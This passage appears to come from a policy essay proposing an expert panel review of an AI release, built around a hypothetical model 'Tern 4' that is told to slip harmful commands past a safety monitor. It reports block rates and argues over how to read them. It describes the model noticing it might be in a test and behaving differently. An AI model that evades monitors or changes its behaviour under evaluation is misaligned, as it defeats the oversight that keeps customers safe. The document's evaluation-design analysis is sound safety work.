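| 0 | Agency announces its decision and reasons |

This schedule gives the reviewer 25 days with the finished model. A 30-day limit would cut that to 13 unless the other steps became shorter too. The reviewer lists the dangers before reading the safety case so that the developer's choice of topics doesn't limit the review.

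The voting question is "Has the developer shown that the monitor would stop at least 95% of harmful commands when customers run Tern 4 unattended?"

In the agreed test, Tern 4 has instructions to slip one harmful command past the monitor in each of 400 runs. The developer's document states the result this way:

> The monitor stopped the harmful command in 384 of 400 runs, or 96%. This exceeds the 95% pass mark that we and the reviewer agreed on before testing.

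The reviewer's document uses the same runs and adds some new ones:

> In 160 of the 400 runs, Tern 4 wrote that it might be in a test, and it made little effort to hide the command. The monitor stopped 94% of the other 240 runs. We then ran 300 tests that looked more like ordinary customer work, and the monitor stopped 91% of them.

| Runs | Commands stopped | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
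| All agreed runs | 384 of 400 | 96.0% | 93.6% to 97.5% |
| Tern 4 mentioned a possible test | 158 of 160 | 98.8% | 95.6% to 99.7% |
| Tern 4 did not mention a test | 226 of 240 | 94.2% | 90.4% to 96.5% |
| Reviewer's new runs | 273 of 300 | 91.0% | 87.2% to 93.7% |

In its reply, the developer objects that the reviewer divided the 400 runs after seeing the results, which the agreed plan didn't allow. The objection is fair, and FDA staff made the same kind of complaint about Capricor. Tern 4 might also have suspected it was being tested without writing that down. Panel members should put little weight on the 94% figure.

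The new runs are harder to dismiss, because the reviewer filed the plan for them in advance and the whole confidence interval is below 95%. The developer replies that the reviewer told Tern 4 more about how the monitor works than a customer could. If so, the test was unrealistically hard. The reviewer can settle this before the meeting by repeating the runs without the extra information.

Even the developer's own result of 96% doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 95%, because the interval around it extends below that pass mark. When the two sides agreed on the pass mark, they should have specified whether the estimate or the bottom of the interval had to exceed it. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the requirement should apply to the bottom of the interval.

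The panel still has to consider what either block rate would mean in use. If attackers made 1,000 attempts a month, a monitor that stopped 96% would let 40 through, and one that stopped 91% would let 90 through. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how much damage one command could do and how useful Tern 4 would be to everyone else. The voting question doesn't cover that judgment, which is the agency's to make, but members can comment on it when they explain their votes.

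Suppose the repeated runs again come out near 91% and the panel votes 9 to 3 against. The members who voted no say what would have changed their answer, as they do on the FDA's device panels. Most would support a release that required a person to approve any command affecting a computer outside the customer's network. The agency could allow that version on day 0 and ask for a new test before Tern 4 works unattended.
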